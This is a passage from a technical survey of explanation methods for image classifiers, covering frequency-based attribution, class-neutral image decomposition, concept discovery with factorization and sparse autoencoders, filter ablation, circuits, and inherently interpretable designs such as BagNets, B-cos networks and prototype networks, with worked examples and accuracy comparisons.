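The experiments of Liu and colleagues allow a check. They change the input by gradient descent until the network is surer of its label, then compare the changed input X′ with the original X, frequency by frequency. A frequency's score is

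2·Re(X_k · conj(X′_k)) / |X_k| − |X_k|

where conj flips the sign of the imaginary part and Re takes the real part. If the descent leaves a frequency alone, this reduces to |X_k|, the strength of the wave. So the score starts from sheer size, and the network only adjusts it.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the metric was the gap between the results of deleting the most important components first and deleting the least important first. A larger gap is better.

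| Ranking | Gap |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' method | 6.59 |
| Strength of each wave, ignoring the network | 6.34 |
| Best pixel method | 2.87 |
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 2.62 |

Liu and colleagues point out that their method beats ranking frequencies by strength. But ranking by strength, which doesn't use the network, already achieves more than 90% of the improvement over the best pixel method, so the comparison with pixel methods mostly measures the advantage of using frequencies as units. For the same reason, some striking results reflect the redundancy of photographs, which image compression also relies on, as much as the networks' behavior. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues could zero out up to 90% of the wavelet coefficients without lowering the score, and Liu and colleagues found that a vision transformer needs only 4% of the frequencies to label 80% of photographs correctly.

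### Class-neutral images

Waves and wavelets are the same for every classifier. Kadar and Gilboa instead let the classifier define the components. They call an image class-agnostic, or neutral, if the classifier gives all c classes the same probability:

p_1(ψ) = p_2(ψ) = … = p_c(ψ) = 1/c

For a photograph x, they look for the neutral image that is closest to it:

minimise d(x, ψ) over all neutral images ψ

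The distance d is the sum of the absolute pixel differences plus the straight-line distance. The solution, ψ, is the neutral part of the photograph x, and the remainder, x − ψ, is the distinct part. The distinct part has colours and fine detail, so in principle it can show that a pepper's redness mattered, which a heat map with one number per pixel cannot.

Kadar and Gilboa first tried to solve this directly. Starting from the photograph, they used gradient descent to make the class probabilities more equal. The search quickly reached almost perfect neutrality, but the distinct part looked like noise. They remark that the result is closer to an adversarial attack and note that the problem has many local minima.

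With two classes, finding the closest neutral image is the same as finding the smallest adversarial perturbation. A neutral image lies on the boundary where the label flips, so the closest one is the photograph plus the smallest change that takes it to the boundary. The distinct part is that change with its sign reversed.

A linear classifier makes this concrete. Let its label depend on the sign of w·x, with weights (0.6, −0.8) and pixels (3, 4), so that w·x = −1.4. Using only straight-line distance, the closest neutral image is

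x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w = (3.84, 2.88)

The distinct part is (−0.84, 1.12), which is a multiple of the weights and looks nothing like the image. In an ordinary deep network, a change too small to see is often enough to reach the boundary. A better search would find an even smaller change, so the noise is probably the correct solution to the problem as stated, not a failure of the optimization.

The direct solution makes the smallest change to the image that cancels the classifier's preference, and this change need not alter the features that produced the preference. Painting over the object would also remove the evidence, but it would change the image more. A change that looks like noise therefore does not mean the network based its label on noise.

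This suggests trying direct optimization on an adversarially trained network, which Kadar and Gilboa do not report. The gradients of such networks tend to resemble objects, so the optimization might give a readable distinct part with no further help. Any readable structure would then have to come from the classifier.

### Letting a generator draw the parts

Their own solution restricts the search to images that a generative model can produce. It uses several generators based on style transfer, which turns an image of one class into a similar image of another, such as a cat into a dog. One generator produces the distinct part, and the outputs of the others add up to the neutral part.

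Three pressures during training push class information into the right place.

- The combined output has to resemble the input photograph, and a separate network, the discriminator, has to accept it as realistic.
- When the system aims for a different class, the classifier has to assign that class to the result. The distinct part is set to zero in this case, which favours explanations that show something present over ones that subtract something.
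- The system randomly blends neutral parts made for the original class with neutral parts made for the other class. The blend is reliable only if the two are nearly identical, so differences between the classes have to move into the distinct part.

These demands conflict, because no picture can pass for every other class at once. The neutral part is therefore a compromise. In a test with cats, dogs and wild animals, the classifier often favoured one of the wrong classes for this part instead of giving all three equal probabilities. Recombining the parts also restores the photograph only approximately. After training, an explanation takes a single pass, but each new classifier and dataset requires slow training from the start.

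Kadar and Gilboa tested the method on a ResNet-18, a small network with two convolutions, and the discriminator, but not on ResNet-50 or WideResNet-28-10. Each dataset had only a few classes. For peppers, the distinct part showed the colour. For portraits with and without added noise, it showed the noise, while the heat maps gave only partial explanations.

They also subtracted the distinct part in ten steps and averaged the classifier's accuracy over those steps, where lower is better. The averages ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 on five datasets, compared with 0.83 to 0.95 for the best heat map on each. For heat maps, they subtracted the photograph multiplied by the map's values, which removes very little if only a few pixels are bright. Random maps beat every heat map on two of the datasets, so this comparison doesn't show how good the heat maps are.

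### Does the picture describe the classifier or the generator?

A generator trained on cats and dogs learns how cats and dogs differ, so it could draw whiskers and fur in the distinct part even if the classifier used only the background. Kolek and colleagues chose not to use a generator in CartoonX for a similar reason, since it would be unclear whether the explanation came from the classifier or the generator. The noise experiment doesn't rule this out, because noise was the only difference between the two classes and a generator would have learned it even without using the classifier.

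The pictures in the main text of *DXAI* add to the doubt because they explain the discriminator, a classifier trained alongside the generators. Kadar and Gilboa chose it because it was the most accurate, and they report similar pictures for ResNet-18.

Their best reply is an experiment in which they trained the system for one classifier and tested its distinct parts on another. The numbers are again average accuracies during subtraction.

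| Images | Made for ResNet-18, tested on ResNet-18 | Made for small network, tested on ResNet-18 | Made for small network, tested on small network | Made for ResNet-18, tested on small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.610 | 0.917 | 0.546 | 0.871 |
| Celebrity portraits | 0.606 | 0.809 | 0.591 | 0.807 |
| Brain scans | 0.490 | 0.629 | 0.562 | 0.787 |
| Aerial photographs of cars | 0.793 | 0.914 | 0.729 | 0.903 |

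In all eight comparisons, a distinct part made for the tested classifier lowered its accuracy more than one made for the other classifier. If the parts only described the data, they should have worked about equally well on both classifiers, so the distinct parts contain something specific to the classifier they were made for.

However, the classifier may be responding to something in the distinct parts that a viewer doesn't see. The generators are trained to fool one particular classifier, and a faint adversarial pattern on top of ordinary whiskers and fur would do this well and produce the same table. Repeating the test after filtering the fine, barely visible detail out of the distinct parts would help to distinguish the effect of such a pattern from that of the visible features. A stronger test would train two classifiers to rely on different known cues, such as colour and shape, and check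 whether the pictures differ accordingly.

Kadar and Gilboa can also defend the generator as a deliberate restriction. The closest neutral image found without it is accurate but unreadable. The generator limits the picture to showing only which realistic differences between the classes affect this classifier's output. This is useful to know, but it is not a complete list of what the network uses.

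They suggest diffusion models as better generators, and newer work uses these models, but to edit images rather than to split them into parts that add up to the original. *DiffEx* (2025), which explains classifiers of microscope images of cells, includes the classifier in the generator's training and criticises an earlier diffusion method for leaving it out. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) needs no training. It takes a vocabulary of visual attributes from a vision-language model and uses a text-to-image model to explain the classifier in those terms. This makes the explanations easy to read, but a cue missing from the vocabulary, such as a faint noise pattern, cannot appear in them.

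## Finding concepts in the network's internal features

A heat map shows which part of a photograph influenced the prediction, but the viewer has to guess which features of that part mattered. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a ResNet-50 that labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". An ordinary heat map did not explain the mistake, but their method found two patterns behind it, which they called "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in photographs of shovels, and people often wear ski pants when they clear snow.

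These methods look for concepts in the network's activation vector, the list of values its channels produce for a photograph. At ResNet-50's final layer, these values are the 2,048 channel averages. A concept is a direction in the space of these vectors, meaning a fixed pattern across the channels that grows stronger when, say, a rooster's comb is visible.

### From concepts to shares of the logit

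Suppose we have m concept directions v_1 to v_m. We can write the activation vector a as a sum of these directions in different amounts, plus a remainder r that they do not cover:

a = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + … + u_mv_m + r

The final layer is linear, so the logit splits in the same way. With class weights w and constant b,

logit = b + Σ_j u_j (w·v_j) + w·r

Take a network with four channels, an activation vector of (5, 3, 2, 1), "rooster" weights of (1, 2, −1, 3) and no constant.

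| Part | Amount | Direction | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comb | 2 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Feathers | 1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Grass | 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Remainder | | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Total | | (5, 3, 2, 1) | 12 |

The network detects grass, but the grass adds nothing to the logit. The remainder makes up only 1/39 of the vector's squared length but a quarter of the logit, so a small remainder can still be important.

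Splitting the vector in each cell of the final grid, instead of the average of these vectors, gives a separate heat map for each concept. These maps and the map for the remainder add up to the class activation map.

The part of the network after an earlier layer is nonlinear, so dividing the logit among that layer's concepts raises the same problems as dividing it among pixels. The choice of method matters much less at the last layer. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank the concepts there in the best possible order for insertion and deletion tests.

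### Why not use the channels themselves?

The simplest directions are the channels, which need no search. In the example, however, channel 1 has a value of 5, of which 4 comes from the comb and 1 from the grass. The channel therefore responds to two unrelated things, although each of the underlying directions has one meaning. This has little effect on the network's performance, because the other channels distinguish a comb from grass.

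Superposition does not seem to be the only reason for mixed channels. If it were, wider networks should have cleaner channels because they have more room, but Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) found the opposite in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*. They trained a narrow and a wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 64 and 2,048 units in the last hidden layer and the other layers scaled to match. The two were about equally accurate, at 83% and 82%. They then generated images that strongly activate single units, and those for the wide network looked less like natural images.

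But images generated for directions across all units were readable, and they showed more detail in the wide network. Cars of different colours had separate directions, as did horses facing left and right, although the labels don't distinguish them. This suggests that directions may also be easier to interpret than channels in WideResNet-28-10. The evidence is limited because it comes from a visual comparison of small networks without skip connections. Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, found that network size made no difference to how well people understood single units, though they note that their approach assumes features line up with units.

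### Starting from labelled concepts

Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, begin with concepts that people have already outlined in photographs.

1. For each of 660 objects and parts, train a linear classifier to detect the concept in the cells of the final grid. Its weights, centred and scaled to length 1, give the concept's direction q_i.

2. Write the class weights as a sum of these directions by minimising

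‖w − Σ_i s_i q_i‖ with every s_i > 0

The method adds one concept at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the smallest remainder r.

3. Multiply each term by the photograph's activation vector:

logit = b + Σ_i s_i (q_i·a) + r·a

This method splits the class weights instead of the activation vector, so every photograph of a class has the same list of concepts, but each concept's share of the score varies from photograph to photograph. For one photograph of a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, while 40.2% remained unlabelled.

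The sum is exact, but for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes, an average of 65.9% of it was remainder, the part not assigned to any named concept. The concept detectors worked well on this network, with a mean average precision of 0.804, so poor detection is probably not the main reason the remainder is so large. Zhou, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that even a vast list of concepts might leave a remainder, because the network may use visual features that match no human concept.

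### Factoring activations into parts

Matrix factorization finds directions without labels. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, collect the activation vectors from every cell of many photographs of one class. These become the rows of a matrix V, which they approximate by a product of two smaller matrices:

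minimise ‖V − SP‖ with S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0

Each row of P is a concept direction, and S contains the amount of each concept. Because neither matrix has negative entries, concepts can add to each other but not cancel, which favours directions that correspond to parts such as an ear or a mouth.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues show that other popular methods minimise the same error under different constraints. K-means clustering allows only one concept per activation vector, and principal component analysis (PCA) requires directions to be at right angles to each other. The table combines their ResNet-50 results with those of an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which people saw a highlighted part of a photograph and chose the matching concept from five sets of examples.

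| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Change between subsets of the data | People chose the right concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 | 37.8% |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.08 | 66.3% |
| Non-negative factorization | 0.57 | 0.14 | 74.4% |

Non-negative factorization reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA, and people understand its concepts far better. Its advantage over K-means in the last column is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues also ran the final layer on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals. With 30 or more concepts, accuracy fell by 2–5%, although this test included only five classes.

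Factorization can reveal how a network makes mistakes. Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the lemon photographs they examined. The network mislabelled an orange with the same texture as "lemon", and it gave a cathedral roof that label because of the roof's wedge shape.

Some concepts found in the last layers combine several patterns. *CRAFT* breaks down such a concept by taking the 10% of image crops in which it is strongest and factoring their activations again at an earlier layer. People were asked which group a crop fitted better, and they chose the narrower concept over the original about 75% of the time.

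### Sparse autoencoders

Factorization usually looks for a few dozen concepts in one class. A sparse autoencoder looks for thousands across all classes, often several times as many as there are channels. It is a small network trained on the activations of the network under study. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of amounts z, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

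x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a concept direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The second term is needed because, when there are more directions than channels, many combinations of directions can reconstruct the same vector exactly. For example, the vector (3, 3) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 3 times (0, 1), with a penalty of 6λ, but it is also 4.24 times the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 4.24λ. Training therefore favors the single diagonal concept. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest amounts.

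Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested sparse autoencoders on several vision networks, including ResNet-50. One test used collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a concept that was active exactly when the object was present. For a residual network, the TopK autoencoder was right 81.5% of the time, but if all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set. The archetypal version, which requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, reached 96.3%.

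They also compared the dictionary (the set of directions) with ResNet-50's class weights. On average, the TopK direction closest to a class's weights had a similarity of only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. A relaxed archetypal version, which allows small departures from the averages, reached 0.62. A good dictionary can still score low. If the network recognises a rooster by combining a comb, a wattle and feathers, a good dictionary would contain directions for those three features and perhaps none for "rooster".

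In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the final 7 by 7 grid of activations in a ConvNeXt that recognises aircraft. Some features responded to landing gear, cockpits or the struts between a biplane's wings. Others were still mixed, including one that responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s but sometimes to the engine area.

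### Switching off filters

Finding a direction in the activations does not prove that the network uses it. A more direct test is to switch off an internal component and measure the effect. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) does this for 22,720 convolution filters in ResNet-50, using the same idea as LIME.

1. Set the weights of a random 5% of the filters to zero, run the network on the photograph, and record how far the correct class's logit exceeds the highest other logit.

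2. Repeat this for 100,000 random selections.

3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the result from which filters are still on. A filter's coefficient is its attribution.

The formula predicted the effect of new random selections better than four alternatives, including switching off one filter at a time and a gradient-based estimate. Shah and colleagues also used the coefficients to choose which filters to switch off in order to correct mistakes or make a network "forget" a class. These edits needed no further training.

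Filters that can replace each other remain a weak point. If two filters act like the cues in the two-cue example, switching off either one alone has no effect. At a rate of 5%, random selections remove both only about once in 400 selections. Each filter then gets a coefficient of roughly 0.05, although removing both would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Shah and colleagues also caution that switching off part of a network, known as ablation, pushes later layers into unusual states, so it differs from removing that part. In ResNet-50, batch normalization still shifts the output of a zeroed filter, so the channel outputs β − γμ/σ, which may not be zero, at every position.

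In *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, Wu, Su and colleagues search for one small adjustment to the pixels that changes the network's label for all the photographs of a class, then rank the channels by how much their activations fall. This method avoids choosing filters and takes account of channels that work together. But a channel's activation may fall as a side effect of the adjustment even if the channel didn't matter to the label, so the ranking is weaker evidence of cause than ablation.

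### Circuits

Ablation shows that a component matters, but not how the network computes it. Circuit analysis is meant to explain how. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define circuits as features linked by weights, specifically the smallest parts of a network that perform a given task.

The weights between two channels can sometimes be interpreted directly. In a 3 × 3 convolution, nine weights connect an earlier channel to a later one. If the earlier channel detects combs and only the top three weights are large and positive, the later channel responds more strongly when a comb lies just above the centre of the window. Repeating this for the other input channels shows how the later channel combines earlier features. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of curve detectors, whose outputs later units combine to detect more complex shapes.

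This is difficult in ResNet-50 because mixed channels make the recipes ambiguous and because there are many weights to read. A single 1 × 1 convolution that reduces 2,048 channels to 512 has over a million weights.

*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) compares the same channel at three points in a residual block: the block's input, the output of its layers, and the result after the addition and ReLU. For each point, an optimization procedure generates an image that activates the channel strongly. In some channels, the input and the layers' output respond to the same pattern at different sizes, so their sum responds to both sizes. The skip connection therefore helps the network recognise a pattern regardless of its size.

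This explains one step in a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Circuit research on residual image classifiers still seems to consist of such partial explanations, and nobody appears to have traced a ResNet-50 label from pixels to logit in this way. Circuit research began with image networks, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that much of the field then moved to transformers, the architecture behind language models. A July 2026 review by Sawant and Krejčí, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, concentrates on transformers, and the image work in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracts circuits from vision transformers.

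According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, transformers are attractive to study partly because each component adds its output to a shared stream, which lets researchers separate the contributions. WideResNet-28-10 may be easier to analyse in this way than ResNet-50, because its skip path has no ReLU between additions within a group of blocks.

### Are these the network's own units?

Researchers often describe the directions they find as the features that a network uses, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) more cautiously calls them "candidate" directions. One reason for caution is that the same activations can produce different dictionaries, even when the factorization is exact. For example, the activation vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) can be written as weighted sums of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or of the two vectors themselves.

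Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured this for sparse autoencoders by training each one four times with different random starting values. They matched directions across runs as closely as possible and averaged the similarity of the matched pairs. The results below are for DINOv2, a vision transformer.

| Method | Variation in activations explained | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
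| Convex non-negative factorization | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

They interpret an average similarity of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts reappear in a rerun, but the average could be the same if nearly all of them changed somewhat. In either case, a feature from one run may have no close counterpart in the next.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show theoretically that such instability is expected and change the architecture and training to reduce it. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replace the encoder with a separate optimization for each activation vector. Across four vision and language settings, this made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent than the average of six ordinary autoencoders.

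These are good replies to the objection that reruns give different directions, but they do not show that the network itself uses the directions. A method can easily produce stable results by limiting which directions it can choose. The archetypal method builds all of its directions from a fixed set of 32,000 typical activations, which partly explains why its runs agree. ResNet-50's channels are the same in every analysis, yet many of them still respond to a mix of concepts.

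The training objective can also distort the directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) considers a network that represents "dog" and "labrador" separately, with "labrador" active only when "dog" is. If the dictionary leaves "labrador" in the remainder, the best "dog" direction includes part of the "labrador" direction. Suppose half the dogs produce the activation (1, 0) and the other half, the labradors, produce (1, 1). The single direction that fits both best is about (0.85, 0.53), although the network's own "dog" direction is (1, 0). More training would not correct this, because the mixed direction is the optimum.

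Reconstruction also loses information. Sharma's autoencoder explained 99.78% of the variation in the activations, but the worked example shows that even a tiny remainder can matter to a logit. At the last layer, a simple remedy is to report the remainder's share, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues do. When switching off a feature, Sharma compares the result with a reconstruction that keeps every feature on, to separate the feature's effect from that of reconstruction error.

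The names given to concepts are the least reliable part of these explanations, and people's confidence in a name is poor evidence that it is right. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to describe ResNet-50's concepts in a word or two, the average similarity between their descriptions was 0.59 for non-negative factorization and 0.52 for PCA, not a significant difference. People were about equally confident with both methods (78%), although they matched PCA's concepts correctly only half as often as those from non-negative factorization.

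Labelled concepts have the same problem. In one explanation of VGG16, the "airplane" direction contributed to the label "crosswalk". Zhou, Sun and colleagues think the network may have been right for the wrong reasons, but the direction could also respond to something that airports and crosswalks share, such as painted tarmac. *Explaining in Diffusion* has a vision-language model choose the words, which removes disagreements between people but can still produce a wrong name.

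Defenders can point out that removing the "ski pants" direction from the astronaut's activations would show how much the "shovel" logit depends on that direction, whatever we call it. To check the name, we would need a separate experiment that shows the network new photographs of ski pants and of other bulky or creased clothing and records which ones activate the direction.

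## Networks built so that their predictions decompose

Finding concepts in a trained network does not show that the network uses them. Some researchers therefore design networks whose computation splits into parts that people can inspect, and call these networks inherently interpretable.

### The argument for interpretable models

Rudin argues that people should base high-stakes decisions on understandable models instead of explaining opaque ones. The argument needs four premises:

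1. People who make high-stakes decisions need to know how a model reached its answer.
2. An explanation added afterwards cannot be fully faithful to a black box.
3. An interpretable model of about the same accuracy usually exists.
4. People can in fact understand the models that researchers call interpretable.

Testing a classifier only shows how well it works in conditions like those of the test. A classifier that recognises one hospital's scanner instead of the disease could pass a test there and fail in the next hospital. This is one reason to want to know how a classifier works, even though doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody understands because trials have shown that they work.

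The second premise rests on Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary. This argument is weaker against explanations of a single prediction. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) cites it in favour of interpretable networks.

Rudin supports the claim about accuracy with cases like COMPAS and with the general argument that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. But COMPAS uses meaningful inputs such as age, and no short list of rules about pixels will recognise a rooster. An interpretable image model has to be a neural network with a restricted design, so for images the claim depends on how accurate such networks are.

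The last premise is the weakest for images, because a restricted network still has millions of weights and people can follow only some steps of its calculation.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, are ResNet-50s with most 3 × 3 convolutions replaced by 1 × 1 convolutions. The largest version keeps five 3 × 3 convolutions, whose adjacent inputs are spaced 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 image pixels apart. Its receptive field is therefore 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 33 pixels wide, compared with more than 400 in an ordinary ResNet-50.

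The network still ends in average pooling and a linear layer, so its logit is an average over patches:

logit of class c = (1/N) Σ_patches g_c(patch)

Here g_c is the logit the network would output for the patch alone. The class activation map now shows exactly how much each patch contributed, and nothing outside the patch can affect that contribution.

Because of this locality, two pixels more than 32 pixels apart never share a patch, so the interaction between them is zero. If a rooster's comb and wattle were that far apart, a BagNet could not reproduce the two-cue example, in which the second cue adds nothing once the first is present. It also cannot detect whether a head is above a body, because the sum over patches does not depend on their positions.

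Brendel and Bethge reported that the network's top five guesses included the right class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, against about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. That is a moderate loss for a network that ignores all large shapes. The map shows how much each patch counts as evidence for a rooster, but not why, because dozens of layers still process the pixels inside the patch.

### Layers that are linear for each image

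A ReLU network is also linear in a small region around each image, but gradient times input usually gives poor maps. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, blame the highly nonlinear way in which such a network selects its linear map. Their CoDA-Nets consist of units that compute their own weights from the input x:

w(x) = g(ABx + b)

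output = w(x)·x = ‖w(x)‖ ‖x‖ cos(angle between w(x) and x)

A and B are trained matrices, b is a trained constant, and g rescales the weights to a length of at most 1. The output cannot exceed ‖x‖, and it comes close only if the weights point in nearly the same direction as the input. Training for large outputs therefore makes the weights resemble the input.

The matrices A and B have low rank, so a unit cannot align with every possible input and has to store the most useful patterns. Böhle and colleagues trained one unit of rank 3 on noisy copies of three handwritten digits, and the three directions it learned were the clean digits.

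For a given image, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. The product of these matrices is a single matrix W(x), which gives an exact sum over the pixels:

logit of class c = Σ_i W(x)_ci x_i

Dividing the logits by a large number T during training can also strengthen the alignment, because the network then needs better-aligned weights to reach a confident answer. Raising T from 10 to 1,000 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 93.6% to 93.2%. When Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images in a grid, raising T also put more of the positive attribution on the correct image.

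B-cos networks, a later design from the same group, use fixed weights and a simpler unit. Wolf and colleagues write it as

B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, ŵ)|^B · sgn(cos(x, ŵ))

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and sgn is the sign. This equals the ordinary product ŵ·x multiplied by |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1). With B = 1, the unit is linear. A larger B weakens the response to inputs that match the weights poorly, as the table shows for x = (3, 4) and B = 2.

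| Weights ŵ | Cosine | Linear output | B-cos output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine factor makes the unit nonlinear, so B-cos networks can do without ReLUs. They also have no trained additive constants, the terms that gradient times input leaves out in ResNet-50. Skip connections don't require a rule for dividing relevance between the two paths, because if a block's layers multiply x by a matrix M(x), the whole block multiplies it by M(x) plus the identity matrix.

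Both designs encode each pixel as six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of these. A black pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so it can receive credit for a prediction. Both designs can therefore credit the black ski mask that Integrated Gradients misses with a black baseline.

### A ResNet-50 that outputs a weight for each pixel

A more direct approach changes only the final layer of ResNet-50. In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023) replaced it with a layer that outputs, for each class, a weight for every colour value of every pixel. The logit for a class is the sum of the image's colour values, each multiplied by its weight for that class. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights discourages the network from using many pixels.

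Kadra and colleagues fine-tuned the pixel-weight network and an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 five times each. The pixel-weight network reached 87.49 ± 1.73% accuracy and the ordinary one 88.76 ± 1.50%. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so much variation between runs, the test could easily have missed a real loss of one point. Both results are well below the 96% of WideResNet-28-10. The researchers judged the resulting image maps by eye.

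The design scales poorly to large images and many classes. For a CIFAR-10 image at its original size, it must generate 3,072 × 10 = 30,720 weights. For ResNet-50's usual input size and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would have to generate about 150 million, and a final layer that computed them from 2,048 channels would have about 308 billion weights of its own.

### Comparing parts of a photograph with learned examples

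Prototype networks are meant to explain a label by pointing to similar examples: this wing looks like that wing from a training photograph. The best-known one is ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop. It replaces the final layer with a comparison:

1. Measure the distance d between a learned vector, the prototype, and the activation vector in each cell of the final grid.
2. Convert each distance into a similarity, ln((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), and keep only the highest. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7.
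3. Add up the similarities for all prototypes, each multiplied by a weight, to get the logit.

During training, a projection step replaces each prototype with the nearest activation vector from a training image of its class. The network can then display the matching patch of that image. Peng, He and Chen (2025) found in *ProtoSolo* that skipping this step raised ProtoPNet's accuracy on car models from 86.1% to 89.9%. Without projection, the displayed patch is only similar to the prototype the network uses.

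Keeping only the highest similarity also makes the usual heat maps misleading. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, point out that these maps colour every cell that resembles the prototype, although only the best-matching cell affects the logit. So the values in a map do not add up to the score.

Another difficulty is the number of comparisons a person has to check. ProtoPNet uses ten prototypes per class. Peng and colleagues built a network on ResNet-50 that also learns ten per class but uses only the most similar one for each prediction. Its accuracy was 89.5% on car models, higher than any of the nine other prototype networks in their comparison, but 74.9% on bird species, compared with 85.4% for the best of the others.

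SIC stores a few whole training images per class and adds up a new image's similarities to them. Its B-cos layers trace each similarity back to pixels, and the resulting maps can show that the network relies on unexpected features. For one stored example of "monitor", much of the evidence came from a keyboard. For one of "person", two ceiling lights contributed strongly, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that the network mistook them for eyes.

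### Converting a trained network

Tan and colleagues split the final layer of an existing network rather than training a new one. They write the weights of a class as a sum of a few part-prototypes, v = p_1 + … + p_k. Each part-prototype has its own heat map, and the maps add up exactly to the class activation map.

To find the parts, Tan and colleagues first factor the activations of a class into non-negative directions and scale these to match v as closely as possible. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 that used only these directions labelled 16.4% of photographs correctly with three parts per class and 28.4% with ten, compared with 75.1% for the original network. They then divide the remainder of v among the parts in the way that changes the parts' heat maps least. The parts now add up to the original weights, so accuracy returns to 75.1%.

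The conversion does not reduce accuracy, but the low intermediate figures show that much of the network's ability to distinguish classes was in the remainder. A viewer sees a part that seems to mean "head" but doesn't learn that much of its effect comes from weights added later to make the sum exact.

In *InfoDisent*, Struski and Tabor (2024) keep the trained layers of ResNet-50 but train a new final stage. This stage mixes the channels by a rotation, keeps only the highest positive and lowest negative value of each new channel, and uses only nonnegative class weights. Each new channel therefore affects the logit through at most two cells, and the five training images that activate it most serve as its prototypes. Struski and Tabor acknowledge that the method explains the new classifier, not the original one.

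### What the designs cost in accuracy

The table compares the designs with ordinary networks. In the first row, accuracy means that the right class is among the top five guesses.

| Design | Images | Ordinary network | Interpretable network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet | about 93% | 87.6% |
| CoDA-Net, 8 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% (ResNet-56) | 93.8% |
| Pixel-weight ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 87.5% |
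| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 75.1% | 65.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Dog breeds | 87.4% | 78.1% |
| TesNet, a later prototype network, ResNet-50 | Dog breeds | 87.4% | 85.7% |
| InfoDisent, ResNet-50 | Dog breeds | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| Split final layer, ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 75.1% | 75.1% |

On dog breeds, SIC with a B-cos ResNet-50 was 3.7 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, though this gap includes the effect of comparing images with stored examples. On chest X-rays, SIC was at most 0.65 points less accurate than the ordinary networks, and on everyday objects it was slightly more accurate.

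Small differences in such tables mean little, because the networks can also differ in training or size. On uncropped bird photographs, Struski and Tabor list three prototype networks based on ResNet-50 at 84.8% to 88.0%, compared with 78.7% for ResNet-50 itself. Restricting the last layers is unlikely to add nine points, so the networks were probably trained differently. A larger CoDA-Net reached 96.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a WideResNet-28-2, which is a much smaller network.

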